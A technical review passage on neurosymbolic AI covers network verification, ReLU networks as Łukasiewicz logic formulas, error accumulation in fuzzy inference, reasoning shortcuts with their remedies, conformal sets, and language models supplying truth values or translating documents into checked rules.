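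No such layer can enforce the robustness rules. They require the network to recognise the correct class throughout a region, and a layer that processes one image at a time has access to neither the correct class nor the predictions for nearby images. The clothing/footwear rule also depends on the correct class, so such a layer cannot enforce it either. These rules need a proof about the trained network, as does the car's rule unless the engineer adds a layer that limits the controller's output.

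Marabou's queries can contain linear comparisons between a network's inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues report that Vehicle rejects rules with non-linear comparisons, such as a limit on the product of two outputs, and rules that alternate "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every obstacle there is a safe speed". Someone must also write down what counts as correct, which is hard for images and language, so most rules about images cover only small changes to examples that people have already labelled. For rules about learned concepts, Marconato and colleagues warn that a proof that a car stops for pedestrians is worth little if the car's "pedestrian" output has the wrong meaning.

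Layers require heavy computation at a different stage. Lazzari and colleagues compile the ontology into a circuit once, before training. The circuit is fast to use, but the computation needed to compile it can grow exponentially with the ontology's size. With a ten-minute limit, their compiler failed on some ontologies with no more than 25 classes and 25 relations.

Buleshnyi and colleagues tested a layer that can enforce rules about numerical outputs, expressed as combinations of linear inequalities. Preparing the layer timed out when there were more than two clauses per output, and where it ran, its predictions were less accurate than the plain network's. Running a solver after each prediction worked in every setting and improved accuracy, but it requires solving a new optimisation problem for each prediction that breaks a rule.

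## Are ordinary neural networks already formulas of a real-valued logic?

The network verifier Marabou and the logic solver SoCRAtic can both split their problems into linear cases because ReLU neurons and the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic all compute piecewise linear functions. If a ReLU network has integer weights and biases and its output stays between 0 and 1, some Łukasiewicz formula exactly equals the network's output for all inputs between 0 and 1. With a few extra connectives, the same is true for fractional weights.

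### McNaughton's theorem

In 1951, Robert McNaughton worked out which functions Łukasiewicz formulas can compute. A function that takes n truth degrees and returns one is the truth function of some formula exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is continuous.
- It consists of finitely many linear pieces of the form m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, where b and all the m's are integers.

Every formula meets these conditions because the connectives are continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients, and combining such functions always gives another. The hard part of the theorem is proving that every function of this kind can be written as a formula.

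The theorem also implies that no Łukasiewicz formula computes x/2, because the slope of x/2 is not an integer, and that no formula has the degree 0.5 under every assignment.

### One function, written twice

Write ReLU(t) for max(0, t), the output of a ReLU neuron with input t. Each connective is then a very small network:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x or y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

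Chaining such pieces turns any Łukasiewicz formula into a ReLU network with integer weights. Conversely, a ReLU network with integer weights computes a continuous function whose linear pieces have integer coefficients. If the network's output stays between 0 and 1, McNaughton's theorem guarantees that some Łukasiewicz formula expresses the same function.

A network can compute the absolute difference of x and y with two hidden neurons, as ReLU(x−y) + ReLU(y−x). If x is 0.9 and y is 0.6, the neurons return 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.3.

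To find the formula, put "not y" in place of y in the strong "and". This gives ReLU(x + (1−y) − 1), which is ReLU(x−y). One neuron therefore computes "x and not y", and the other computes "y and not x". At least one of them is always 0, so their sum never exceeds 1 and the strong "or" simply adds them. The network computes

(x and not y) or (y and not x).

In two-valued logic, this formula means that exactly one of x and y is true. In Łukasiewicz logic, its degree is the distance between the degrees of x and y.

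### Extracting a formula from a network

In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) gave an algorithm that finds a formula for a network with any number of inputs. They report that the two earlier methods worked only for functions of one input. Their algorithm uses clipped neurons, which output clip(t), the value t limited to the range from 0 to 1.

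1. Replace every ReLU neuron with clipped ones. The network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each neuron's input has a largest possible value. If this is at most 1, clip(t) equals ReLU(t). If it is between 1 and 2, ReLU(t) equals clip(t) + clip(t−1), and larger values need more terms.
2. Turn each clipped neuron into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time. Suppose the neuron computes clip(f), where x has a positive weight in f, and let g be f with that weight reduced by 1. Then clip(f) = (clip(g) or x) and clip(g+1). For a negative weight, first rewrite clip(f) as "not clip(1−f)".
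3. Substitute the formulas for each layer into those for the next.

For the neuron clip(x−y), g is −y, so step 2 gives "(clip(−y) or x) and clip(1−y)". Since clip(−y) is always 0 and clip(1−y) is "not y", this simplifies to "x and not y". The other neurons work the same way, and the algorithm recovers the formula for the absolute difference.

Another example in the paper is the function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x−1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its extracted formula is "(x or x) and not (x and x)". In two-valued logic this reduces to "x and not x", a contradiction, but in Łukasiewicz logic it is fully true when x is 0.5. Someone who read the formula in two-valued logic would wrongly conclude that the network always returns 0.

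### How long the formulas get

Zhang and Bölcskei measure a formula's length by counting how often atomic statements occur in it. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, the neuron's formula has a length of at most 2ᵐ − 1, which is 1,023 for m = 10 and about a billion for m = 30.

The formula's length also depends on how the network is built. Feeding the rise-and-fall function into itself s times produces a zigzag with 2ˢ linear pieces. A deep network that computes this zigzag by repeating the same small block s times gives a formula of length 4ˢ, or 1,024 for s = 5. A network that computes it with a single hidden layer gives a formula whose length grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹, which for s = 5 is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

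Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas of length 4 to 14, converted them into deep networks, and extracted formulas from the networks. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. But these networks got their structure from short formulas, and a network trained on data may have no such structure to recover.

Trained networks rarely have integer weights. For rational weights, the algorithm adds connectives that divide a truth degree by a whole number. If a neuron's weights and bias have common denominator s, the algorithm splits it into s neurons with integer weights. For real weights, it adds connectives that multiply a truth degree by any constant from 0 to 1, so it can remove a weight such as 0.37 in one step. For example, the neuron clip(x/√2 − 2y) becomes "(x/√2) and not (y or y)".

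Even so, a neuron with n inputs and weights between −1 and 1 can need a formula of length 2ⁿ − 1. For an image of 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶. A computer can handle such a formula because most of it is repetition. After the algorithm has removed k inputs, at most k+1 different expressions remain, so a program that stores each expression once needs only about 300,000, though that is still too many for a person to read.

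### Networks whose values leave the unit interval

McNaughton's theorem covers inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, but ordinary networks also use negative numbers and numbers above 1. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) choose a large enough number k and represent each value v by the truth degree (k+v)/2k. The value −k becomes 0, the value 0 becomes ½, and k becomes 1.

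Łukasiewicz logic alone can't express even x+y on this scale. If it could, replacing y with "not x", which represents −x, would give a formula for x−x. That formula would always have the degree ½, which represents 0, and McNaughton's theorem rules out such a formula.

Heiman and colleagues therefore use rational Pavelka logic, which has a constant for every rational degree. They conclude that it has the same expressive power as ReLU networks with rational weights, up to scaling. This conclusion needs a correction because the inputs and outputs may require different scales. The connectives of rational Pavelka logic produce only integer slopes, so no formula matches a neuron that computes ReLU(x/2) if its input and output use the same scale. In their proof, they clear the denominators of the weights but overlook that this also changes the scale of the inputs. The problem doesn't arise for another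 logic in the paper, in which formulas can also multiply a degree by a constant.

### Different networks, same function

Two different networks can compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. But these changes keep the number of layers the same, so they can't turn ReLU(1 − ReLU(1−x)), which has two hidden layers, into ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1), which has one, although both compute clip(x).

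Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, proved that the axioms of the logic account for every such coincidence. They rely on a completeness theorem whose proof C. C. Chang published in 1959. Chang proved that if two Łukasiewicz formulas have the same degree under every assignment, one can be turned into the other by applying a fixed list of equations finitely many times. Most of these equations are familiar, such as "x or y = y or x". A less obvious one is

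(x and not y) or y = (y and not x) or x,

where both sides equal the larger of x and y.

The proof extracts a formula from each network. If two networks compute the same function, their formulas have the same degree of truth under every assignment, so by Chang's theorem the axioms are enough to transform one formula into the other. For example, two networks that compute the larger of x and y give the formulas "y or (x and not y)" and "x or not (not y or x)". Five applications of the axioms, including the equation above, turn the first into the second.

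The axioms can also simplify a network. One network in the paper computes

(x and y) or ((not x and y) and (x and not y)).

Rearranging the second half brings "x" and "not x" together. Their conjunction is always 0, so the second half is also always 0, and an engineer can delete the neurons that compute it.

In its basic form, the theorem requires integer weights and biases, and inputs and output between 0 and 1. Every hidden neuron must be active for some inputs and inactive for others, and must have at least one non-zero outgoing weight. No two neurons in a layer may compute the same function of that layer's inputs. These requirements exclude redundant neurons and make it possible to rebuild the exact network from its extracted formulas. Further axioms extend the theorem to rational and real weights. With real weights, rescaling extends it to inputs from any fixed ranges.

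The intermediate steps in turning one network into another need not be networks. Zhang and Bölcskei rewrite a graph that has a formula at each node, and a single neuron cannot compute some of the intermediate formulas. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the steps. For two-valued circuits, one can rewrite both formulas into a standard form and join the two derivations. Nobody has found such a procedure for Łukasiewicz logic, so the only known general method is to try all derivations until one works.

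### Training networks to become readable rules

One can train a network so that its formula is short, instead of extracting a huge formula afterwards. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this by restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1. With the right bias, each neuron is then exactly a strong "and" or "or" of its inputs, some of which may be negated. For instance, clip(x−y) is "x and not y", and clip(x−y+1) is "x or not y". Logical neural networks also compute connectives, but their weights need not be whole numbers.

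Gradient descent doesn't produce integers by itself, so Leandro compared three ways of getting them:

- Second-order training uses an algorithm called Levenberg–Marquardt on a network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.
- Rounded training computes outputs with rounded weights but updates unrounded copies of them.
- Penalty training adds terms to the loss that pull weights towards −1, 0 and 1.

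The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Dataset | Second-order | Rounded | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% |

Rounded training and penalty training always ended with integer weights. Second-order training did so in all ten runs on MONK-3 and in nine on heart disease, but in none on breast cancer, so its breast cancer score comes from a network with unrounded weights.

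These accuracies are low. On every dataset except MONK-1, penalty training produced networks that give the same answer for every case, so its column shows the accuracy of a constant guess. The best method beats that guess by 0.8 points on mushrooms, 0.7 on heart disease and 3.3 on MONK-2, but does not beat it on breast cancer. MONK-3 is the exception, because even the better of the two constant guesses would score only 52.8%.

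MONK-3 is an artificial problem about classifying robots. A robot belongs to the class if its body isn't octagonal and its jacket isn't blue, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. The best run of second-order training produced the rule "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was right for 97.2% of the test cases. The printed rule omits the specific shape and colour, which are octagonal and blue in the benchmark's definition. Leandro attributes the 2.8% error rate to noisy labels, but only the benchmark's training data is noisy. The errors match the 12 of 432 robots that belong to the class only because they have a green jacket and hold a sword, a condition the extracted rule leaves out.

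For heart disease, one run of penalty training produced a rule that uses 5 of the 22 inputs. It predicts disease unless one of two descriptions fits the patient:

- low resting blood pressure, little change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and no narrowed vessels
- a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels, and chest pain of any type except "asymptomatic"

The rule was right for 85.0% of test patients and identified 21 of the 24 with disease. It also has the advantage that a doctor could check it by hand. But all ten runs of penalty training in the table scored 60.0%, so the run that produced this rule can't be one of them and is weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

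Leandro also proves that wherever a shortcut rejoins the network, the neuron that adds the shortcut's signal to the layer's output is exactly an "and" or an "or", depending on its bias. This requires both signals to be truth degrees, which the design doesn't ensure during training. For example, if the layer returns −0.5 and the shortcut carries 0.8, the neuron returns 0.3, but "0.8 or anything" should be at least 0.8.

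### What a formula allows one to check

Every ReLU network with suitable inputs and outputs has a formula, even an untrained one with random weights, so having a formula is no evidence that a network reasons. Running a network evaluates its formula for one assignment, whereas deduction concerns all assignments that satisfy the premises.

The absolute-difference network returns 0.3 when x is 0.9 and y is 0.6, but it doesn't derive that its output is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.8 and y is at most 0.3. A person or another program can derive this from the formula. "Not y" is at least 0.7, so "x and not y" is at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and joining it to another statement with "or" can't lower the value.

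The formula's atomic statements are the network's inputs. A formula about blood pressure is therefore meaningful to a doctor. When the input is a photograph, however, the atomic statements are of the form "pixel 312 is bright", and none is about an object in the photograph, such as a cat. Each hidden neuron also has a formula, but it too is about pixels and isn't guaranteed to match a concept people have a word for.

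A formula is more useful for comparing networks. Two networks with formulas A and B compute the same function exactly when "A if and only if B" is fully true under every assignment, and any counterexample is an input on which they differ. Checking this is, in the worst case, as hard as checking entailment in two-valued logic. But if an engineer simplifies a verified controller and shows that the old and new networks are equivalent, every property proved for the old one also holds for the new one. As with other proofs about networks, this assumes exact arithmetic. A derivation of the equivalence from the axioms would also serve as a certificate that a simple program could check line by line.

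Limits on inputs and outputs can also be written as premises and conclusions with truth bounds, so the completeness theorems for Łukasiewicz logic apply to them. In practice, a verifier like Marabou is usually better because it works on the neurons directly, without writing out an exponentially long formula.

A claim that two networks are equivalent must specify the inputs it covers. The formulas "x or x" and "x" agree when x is 0 or 1, but when x is 0.5 the first has degree 1 and the second 0.5. Zhang and Bölcskei show that extra axioms capture agreement on a finite grid of inputs, such as the values available to a chip with limited precision. Two networks can therefore be interchangeable on one chip but give different outputs on a more precise one.

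## What remains of the guarantees when the learned truth values are wrong?

Soundness ensures that a conclusion is as true as the premises require, so it does not protect against wrong premises. If a network's truth degrees are all slightly too high, the error can build up over several inference steps. If one of its symbols has the wrong meaning, a system can reason perfectly and predict every label correctly, yet still misidentify what is in its input.

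### Small errors in a long chain

Suppose a statement A₀ has a degree of at least 0.95, and so does each of the ten rules from "if A₀ then A₁" to "if A₉ then A₁₀". The guaranteed degree can fall at each step, as in the sorites paradox. If the guaranteed degree of one statement is a, that of the next is a − 0.05 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.95a in product logic, and min(a, 0.95) in Gödel logic.

| Rules applied | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
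|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The last row depends on eleven numbers, one for A₀ and ten for the rules, so its value is 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 in product logic. To guarantee 0.9 after ten rules in either logic, each number would have to be just over 0.99.

The Gödel figure is a correct deduction from stronger premises. In Gödel logic, a rule has a degree of at least 0.95 only if its then-part is at least as true as its if-part, or is itself at least 0.95. Suppose the statements' degrees fall by 0.05 at each step, from 0.95 for A₀ to 0.45 for A₁₀. In Łukasiewicz logic every rule then has degree 0.95. In Gödel logic the first rule has degree 0.90 and the last only 0.45, so the assumption that every rule has degree 0.95 is false. An engineer who makes that assumption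 in Gödel logic has already ruled out the gradual loss that the calculation was supposed to reveal.

The Gödel figure is especially misleading if the numbers are success rates measured on data. Suppose that in five of 100 cases, A₀ and all the later statements are false. In another five, A₀ is true but every later statement is false, and each of the other nine rules fails in the same way in five cases of its own. If each rule is read as "not A or B", it holds in 95 cases, but A₁₀ is true in only 45. The Łukasiewicz bound gives exactly this rate, 0.45, while Gödel logic gives 0.95. If 0.95 instead means that each statement is true in 95% of the cases where the previous one is true, the product bound of 0.57 is the right one.

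The eleven learned truth values may be too high. If the correct value of each is 0.93, the bounds should have been 0.23, 0.45 and 0.93. The Gödel bound changes least, because a minimum never moves by more than the largest change in its inputs. But this stability only helps when the errors are small. If even one of the ten rules is completely false, the guaranteed degree of A₁₀ is 0 in all three logics.

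### A network that flips both bits

Suppose a system receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and has to predict a label that is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. Its designers build in this rule, called exclusive-or, and train the system on pairs of images with the correct labels, but don't tell it which bits the images show. The system could then learn to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

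| True bits | Learned bits | Label from the true bits | Label from the learned bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flipped network predicts every label correctly and never breaks the rule, but it misreads every image. This is called a reasoning shortcut. More training data of the same kind would not help, because it and the correct network predict the same label for every possible input.

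Intermediate truth degrees don't help distinguish the two networks either. Exclusive-or can be written as "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". If "not x" is 1−x, negating both x and y swaps the two halves of this formula, so its truth degree stays the same for all values of x and y. The two networks therefore have the same loss whichever t-norm is used.

A shortcut does no harm as long as only the labels matter, but Marconato and colleagues show how it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the learned symbols. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops correctly. But if engineers install the same network in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on with pedestrians in the road.

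### How many shortcuts a task has

Engineers can count the shortcuts before training. They count the mappings from true combinations of symbols to learned combinations that give the right label for every combination in the training data, then subtract one for the correct mapping. This count assumes that each input shows one definite combination and that each combination has one label.

For exclusive-or, a network that reads both images together can map each of the four combinations to any combination with the same label. There are two options for each, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings work, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network must apply the same function to each image separately, only four functions are possible: reading the bit correctly, flipping it, always answering 0, and always answering 1. The last two always predict the label 0, so the flip is the only shortcut left.

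When M combinations share a label, they multiply the number of working mappings by Mᴹ. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so a network that reads both digits together has 10¹⁰ working mappings for that sum alone. The program countrss estimates such numbers by turning the conditions into a logical formula and approximately counting its solutions.

The number of shortcuts is the same for DeepProbLog, semantic loss, logic tensor networks and abductive learning, which works backwards from each label to find symbols that would explain it. All four agree with two-valued logic when every symbol is definitely true or false, so a mapping that works for one works for all. An output layer that enforces the rules doesn't prevent shortcuts, because a shortcut doesn't break any rule.

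Systems based on fuzzy logic may have further shortcuts that use intermediate degrees. A theorem by Marconato and colleagues rules these out when the count is zero, provided that mixing two combinations with different labels always makes the predicted label less certain. They state that logic tensor networks meet this condition if their connectives come from t-norms, but Łukasiewicz logic is a counterexample. Suppose a network is evenly split between "a pedestrian and a red light" and "neither", so that each symbol has degree 0.5. The strong "or" then makes "stop" fully true, although "neither" would require the car to go. The product "or" gives 0.75 and so meets the condition in this case. A count of zero is therefore not enough to rule out these shortcuts in a system that uses Łukasiewicz connectives.

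A simple test of the rule also exists for a network that reads k inputs separately with one shared function. The rule passes if setting all k inputs to the same value gives a different label for each value. Addition passes, since 0+0, 1+1 and 2+2 are all different. Exclusive-or fails, because two 0s and two 1s both give the label 0. If a rule fails, a network can predict every label correctly and misread every symbol. If it passes, the share of misread symbols falls to 0 as the share of wrong labels does, but more slowly. With two inputs, the bound on misread symbols shrinks with the square root of the label error, so cutting the label error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10.

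### What it costs to remove them

Sometimes a few more training examples are enough to rule out misreadings that still give the right sums. Suppose a system that reads each digit separately has only two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It gets both sums right even if it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding an example of two 5s with the sum 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and the first example then forces it to read 4 correctly. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 does the same for 3, and therefore for 2.

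Engineers can also train the system on a second task that uses the same symbols. In the original two examples, a network trained on labels for both the sum and the product can still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because neither label depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken in claiming that these labels leave only the correct reading. A third label recording whether the first digit is larger would exclude these swaps.

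| Remedy | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the symbols | People to label them, in the worst case for every combination | Combinations nobody labelled |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples of each symbol | Symbols whose examples don't form separate clusters |
| A second task | Labels for that task | Mappings that work for both tasks |
| Reconstructing the input from the symbols | Another network, which is hard to train on street scenes | Swaps, such as the flipped bits |
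| Processing objects separately | A way to isolate each object in the input | Wrong readings that suit every object, such as the flipped bits |
| Encouraging varied predictions | Very little | Almost any shortcut, since there is no guarantee |

In Marconato and colleagues' comparison of published results, labelling the symbols and using prototypes each prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes. Researchers have tested four remedies, including these two, on a dataset of real driving scenes, and none prevented every shortcut.

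When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which symbols are unreliable. A method called BEARS trains several networks, usually five to ten, to predict the labels well while differing as much as possible in the symbols they assign. In the driving example, the networks' outputs would match for green lights but differ for pedestrians and red lights. Engineers can then treat the symbols that differ as unreliable or have people label only those. A single network usually can't represent this uncertainty because it treats its outputs as independent.

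### Sets that usually contain the right answer

Another approach, conformal prediction, reports several possible answers instead of one. It tests a trained network on calibration examples whose answers are known, and gives each example a score that is high when the network assigned a low probability to the right answer. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th lowest score as a threshold. For a new input, it reports every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, this set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90% however poor the network is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

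*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to systems that predict symbols, called concepts, and then use rules to infer a label. The adapted method, COCOCO, builds one set of concept combinations and one set of labels, and removes everything in either set that has no match in the other. Suppose the task is addition, the concept set contains (7, 5), (7, 6) and (1, 5), and the label set contains 11, 12 and 13. COCOCO removes (1, 5) because its sum, 6, is not in the label set, and removes 11 because no pair adds up to it. This leaves (7, 5) and (7, 6) with the labels 12 and 13. One pass is always enough to make the two sets consistent.

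The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the rules and the way the system applies them:

- Deductive soundness means that the system infers the true label, and no other, from the true concepts.
- Abductive soundness means that the true concepts are among those the system finds when it works backwards from the true label.

Neither assumption requires the network's own concepts to be right. If the original label set misses the true label with probability at most α, and the original concept set misses the true concepts with probability at most β, then each revised set contains the truth with probability at least 1−α−β. The revised concept set, for example, can miss the true combination only if the original concept set missed it or the label set missed the label that would have kept it. If α and β are both 0.1, each revised set contains the truth with probability at least 80%.

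Bortolotti and colleagues tested the method on DeepProbLog with these settings and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows how often the system's best guess had every concept right and how the revision changed the concept sets.

| Dataset | Best guess right | Average set size, before and after | Sets with the true concepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47% | 5.3, 2.9 | 91%, 83% |
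| Photographs in ten classes | 43% | 6.3, 5.9 | 92%, 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.1, 53.5 | 90%, 83% |
| Biased digit addition | 13% | 100, 12.1 | 100%, 90% |

All the revised sets meet the 80% guarantee, but three possible combinations of symptoms are much easier for a doctor to use than 53 readings of one review are for a restaurant owner. A variant of the method lets the user limit the size of the sets. With at most two labels and five concept combinations for each X-ray, the sets contained the true label 91% of the time and the true concepts 89% of the time.

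The digit dataset was designed to cause shortcuts, and the system learned from it without concept labels. Its best guess gave the right sum 72% of the time but the right digits only 13%. Calibration exposed the problem, because the original concept set had to include all 100 pairs of digits to be reliable. The revision then kept only the pairs whose sum was in the label set. The information in the final sets therefore came only from the predicted sums and the rule of addition, not from the network's digit predictions.

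Deductive soundness fails for the photographs because dogs have the same listed attributes as horses, and cars have the same ones as trucks. The true attributes therefore identify the right class only 80% of the time, so the guarantee for the labels falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%. In the experiment, 89% of the label sets contained the right class.

Calibrating the concept sets still requires people to label concepts, and engineers train without such labels to avoid that expense. The guarantee also holds only on average, over inputs like those used for calibration, so it would not apply to the ambulance if engineers had calibrated the system on ordinary driving.

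### A language model as the source of truth values

A language model can assign truth values to statements on almost any subject without special training, but it may confirm a statement when asked one way and reject it when asked another. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) handle such contradictions by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement.

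Allen and colleagues let a language model supply the truth values of the atomic statements, which they collectively call an interpretation. The program asks the model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. It repeats each question several times, takes the majority answer, and stores the result so that the value can't change during a proof. The truth value is the pair of answers. The table shows how often the larger models gave each truth value for 400 question-and-answer pairs from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Half of the 400 pairs contained a correct answer and half a wrong one.

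| Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | False | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory | 31.0% |
| No | No | Unknown | 10.6% |

Each part of the pair can also be "undefined" if a reply fails or is unusable. This makes nine possible values, though "undefined" never occurred in the experiments.

Each value is a pair recording whether a statement is verified and whether it is refuted, rather than a degree of truth. A degree of 0.5 could mean that a statement is half true, that nobody knows, or that the evidence conflicts. The pairs distinguish the last two but can't express the first. They are more like the four states of a logical neural network, except that a contradictory state there shows that the premises can't all hold, while in this logic inference can continue with a contradictory value. For example, if "Valium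 is addictive" is both verified and refuted, nothing follows about ibuprofen. "Not" swaps the two parts of a pair. If neither part is undefined, "A and B" is verified when both statements are verified, and refuted when either is refuted.

The logic's proof system, ACrQ, was already known to be sound and complete for finitely many premises. Allen and colleagues prove that it remains so when a language model supplies the truth values. Any stored list of the model's answers is an ordinary interpretation, and any ordinary interpretation could be stored as such a list, so exactly the same inferences are valid. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, and would hold even if each stored answer came from a coin toss.

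The quality of the answers has to be measured separately. The table gives F1 scores for the larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now outdated), averaged over true and false statements.

| Benchmark | Asked only "true or false?" | Asked to verify and to refute | Share judged true or false by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
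| SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |

The two scores in each row cover different sets of pairs. The first method judged every pair, while the second left out about 40% of them, presumably including many of the hardest. The gain of seven or eight points therefore doesn't show that the second method judges the same pairs better, though withholding an answer at the right times is useful in itself. Models also vary widely in how often they contradict themselves. In one test on SimpleQA, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the statements, while the Claude models did so for about 20%.

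To test the whole system, Allen and colleagues built a knowledge base about medicines from 200 facts and 28 rules, some of which were deliberately false, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and found 92 contradictions between the knowledge base and GPT-4o, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had labelled non-addictive. These contradictions did not stop the program from reasoning about everything else.

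The approach works when the model's answer is right. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model wrongly judges a statement to be simply true or simply false, the error has the same effect as a false fact in any other knowledge base. The model also needs to understand the symbols. It can judge "Addictive(valium)", but it can only answer "unknown" for "Addictive(compound7)".

### Checking what a language model writes down

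In many applications the facts come from a document, such as a contract or a patient's record. In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates the document into facts and rules, and an ordinary program derives the answer. A checker compares each fact or rule with the document before the program may use it. The model must also write facts in a restricted vocabulary that excludes anything in the then-part of a rule, so it can't present the desired conclusion as something the document stated.

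Li and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that every accepted premise has a record of its support in the source, that every certified conclusion follows from the accepted premises, and that deleting a source also deletes the stored conclusions that depend on it. The theorem assumes that the program that verifies the inferences is sound and that the source checker never accepts a fact or rule the source doesn't support. They state that they have not established the second assumption for natural language. In their tests on contracts, the checker was itself a language model, which can misread a clause in the same way as the model that translated it.

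One of these tests indicates how far the checker is from being sound. The system translated each document twice and gave an answer only if both translations led to the same one. With the model DeepSeek, both translations led to the same wrong answer 252 times. Rechecking the sources caught 63 of these errors, but also made the system withhold 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, rechecking caught only 8 of 128 wrong answers and made the system withhold 14 correct ones.

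The logical part of the system was much more successful. On 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of reasoning, a language model answered 84.6% correctly on its own and 87.9% when given the relevant rules. When the model only translated the text and a program did the reasoning, accuracy was 98.8%. The full system, which used two translations and a restricted vocabulary, answered 233 questions (97.1%), all correctly, and declined to answer the other seven.

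Repeating the translation protects only against mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues prove that taking a majority vote over more and more attempts eliminates random errors but not misreadings shared across attempts. If a model misreads 5% of questions in the same way almost every time, more votes can't bring the error rate below about 5%. On the legal questions, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B tended to repeat their mistakes. With either model, the full system answered 7.9 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the better of the two methods without a reasoning program.
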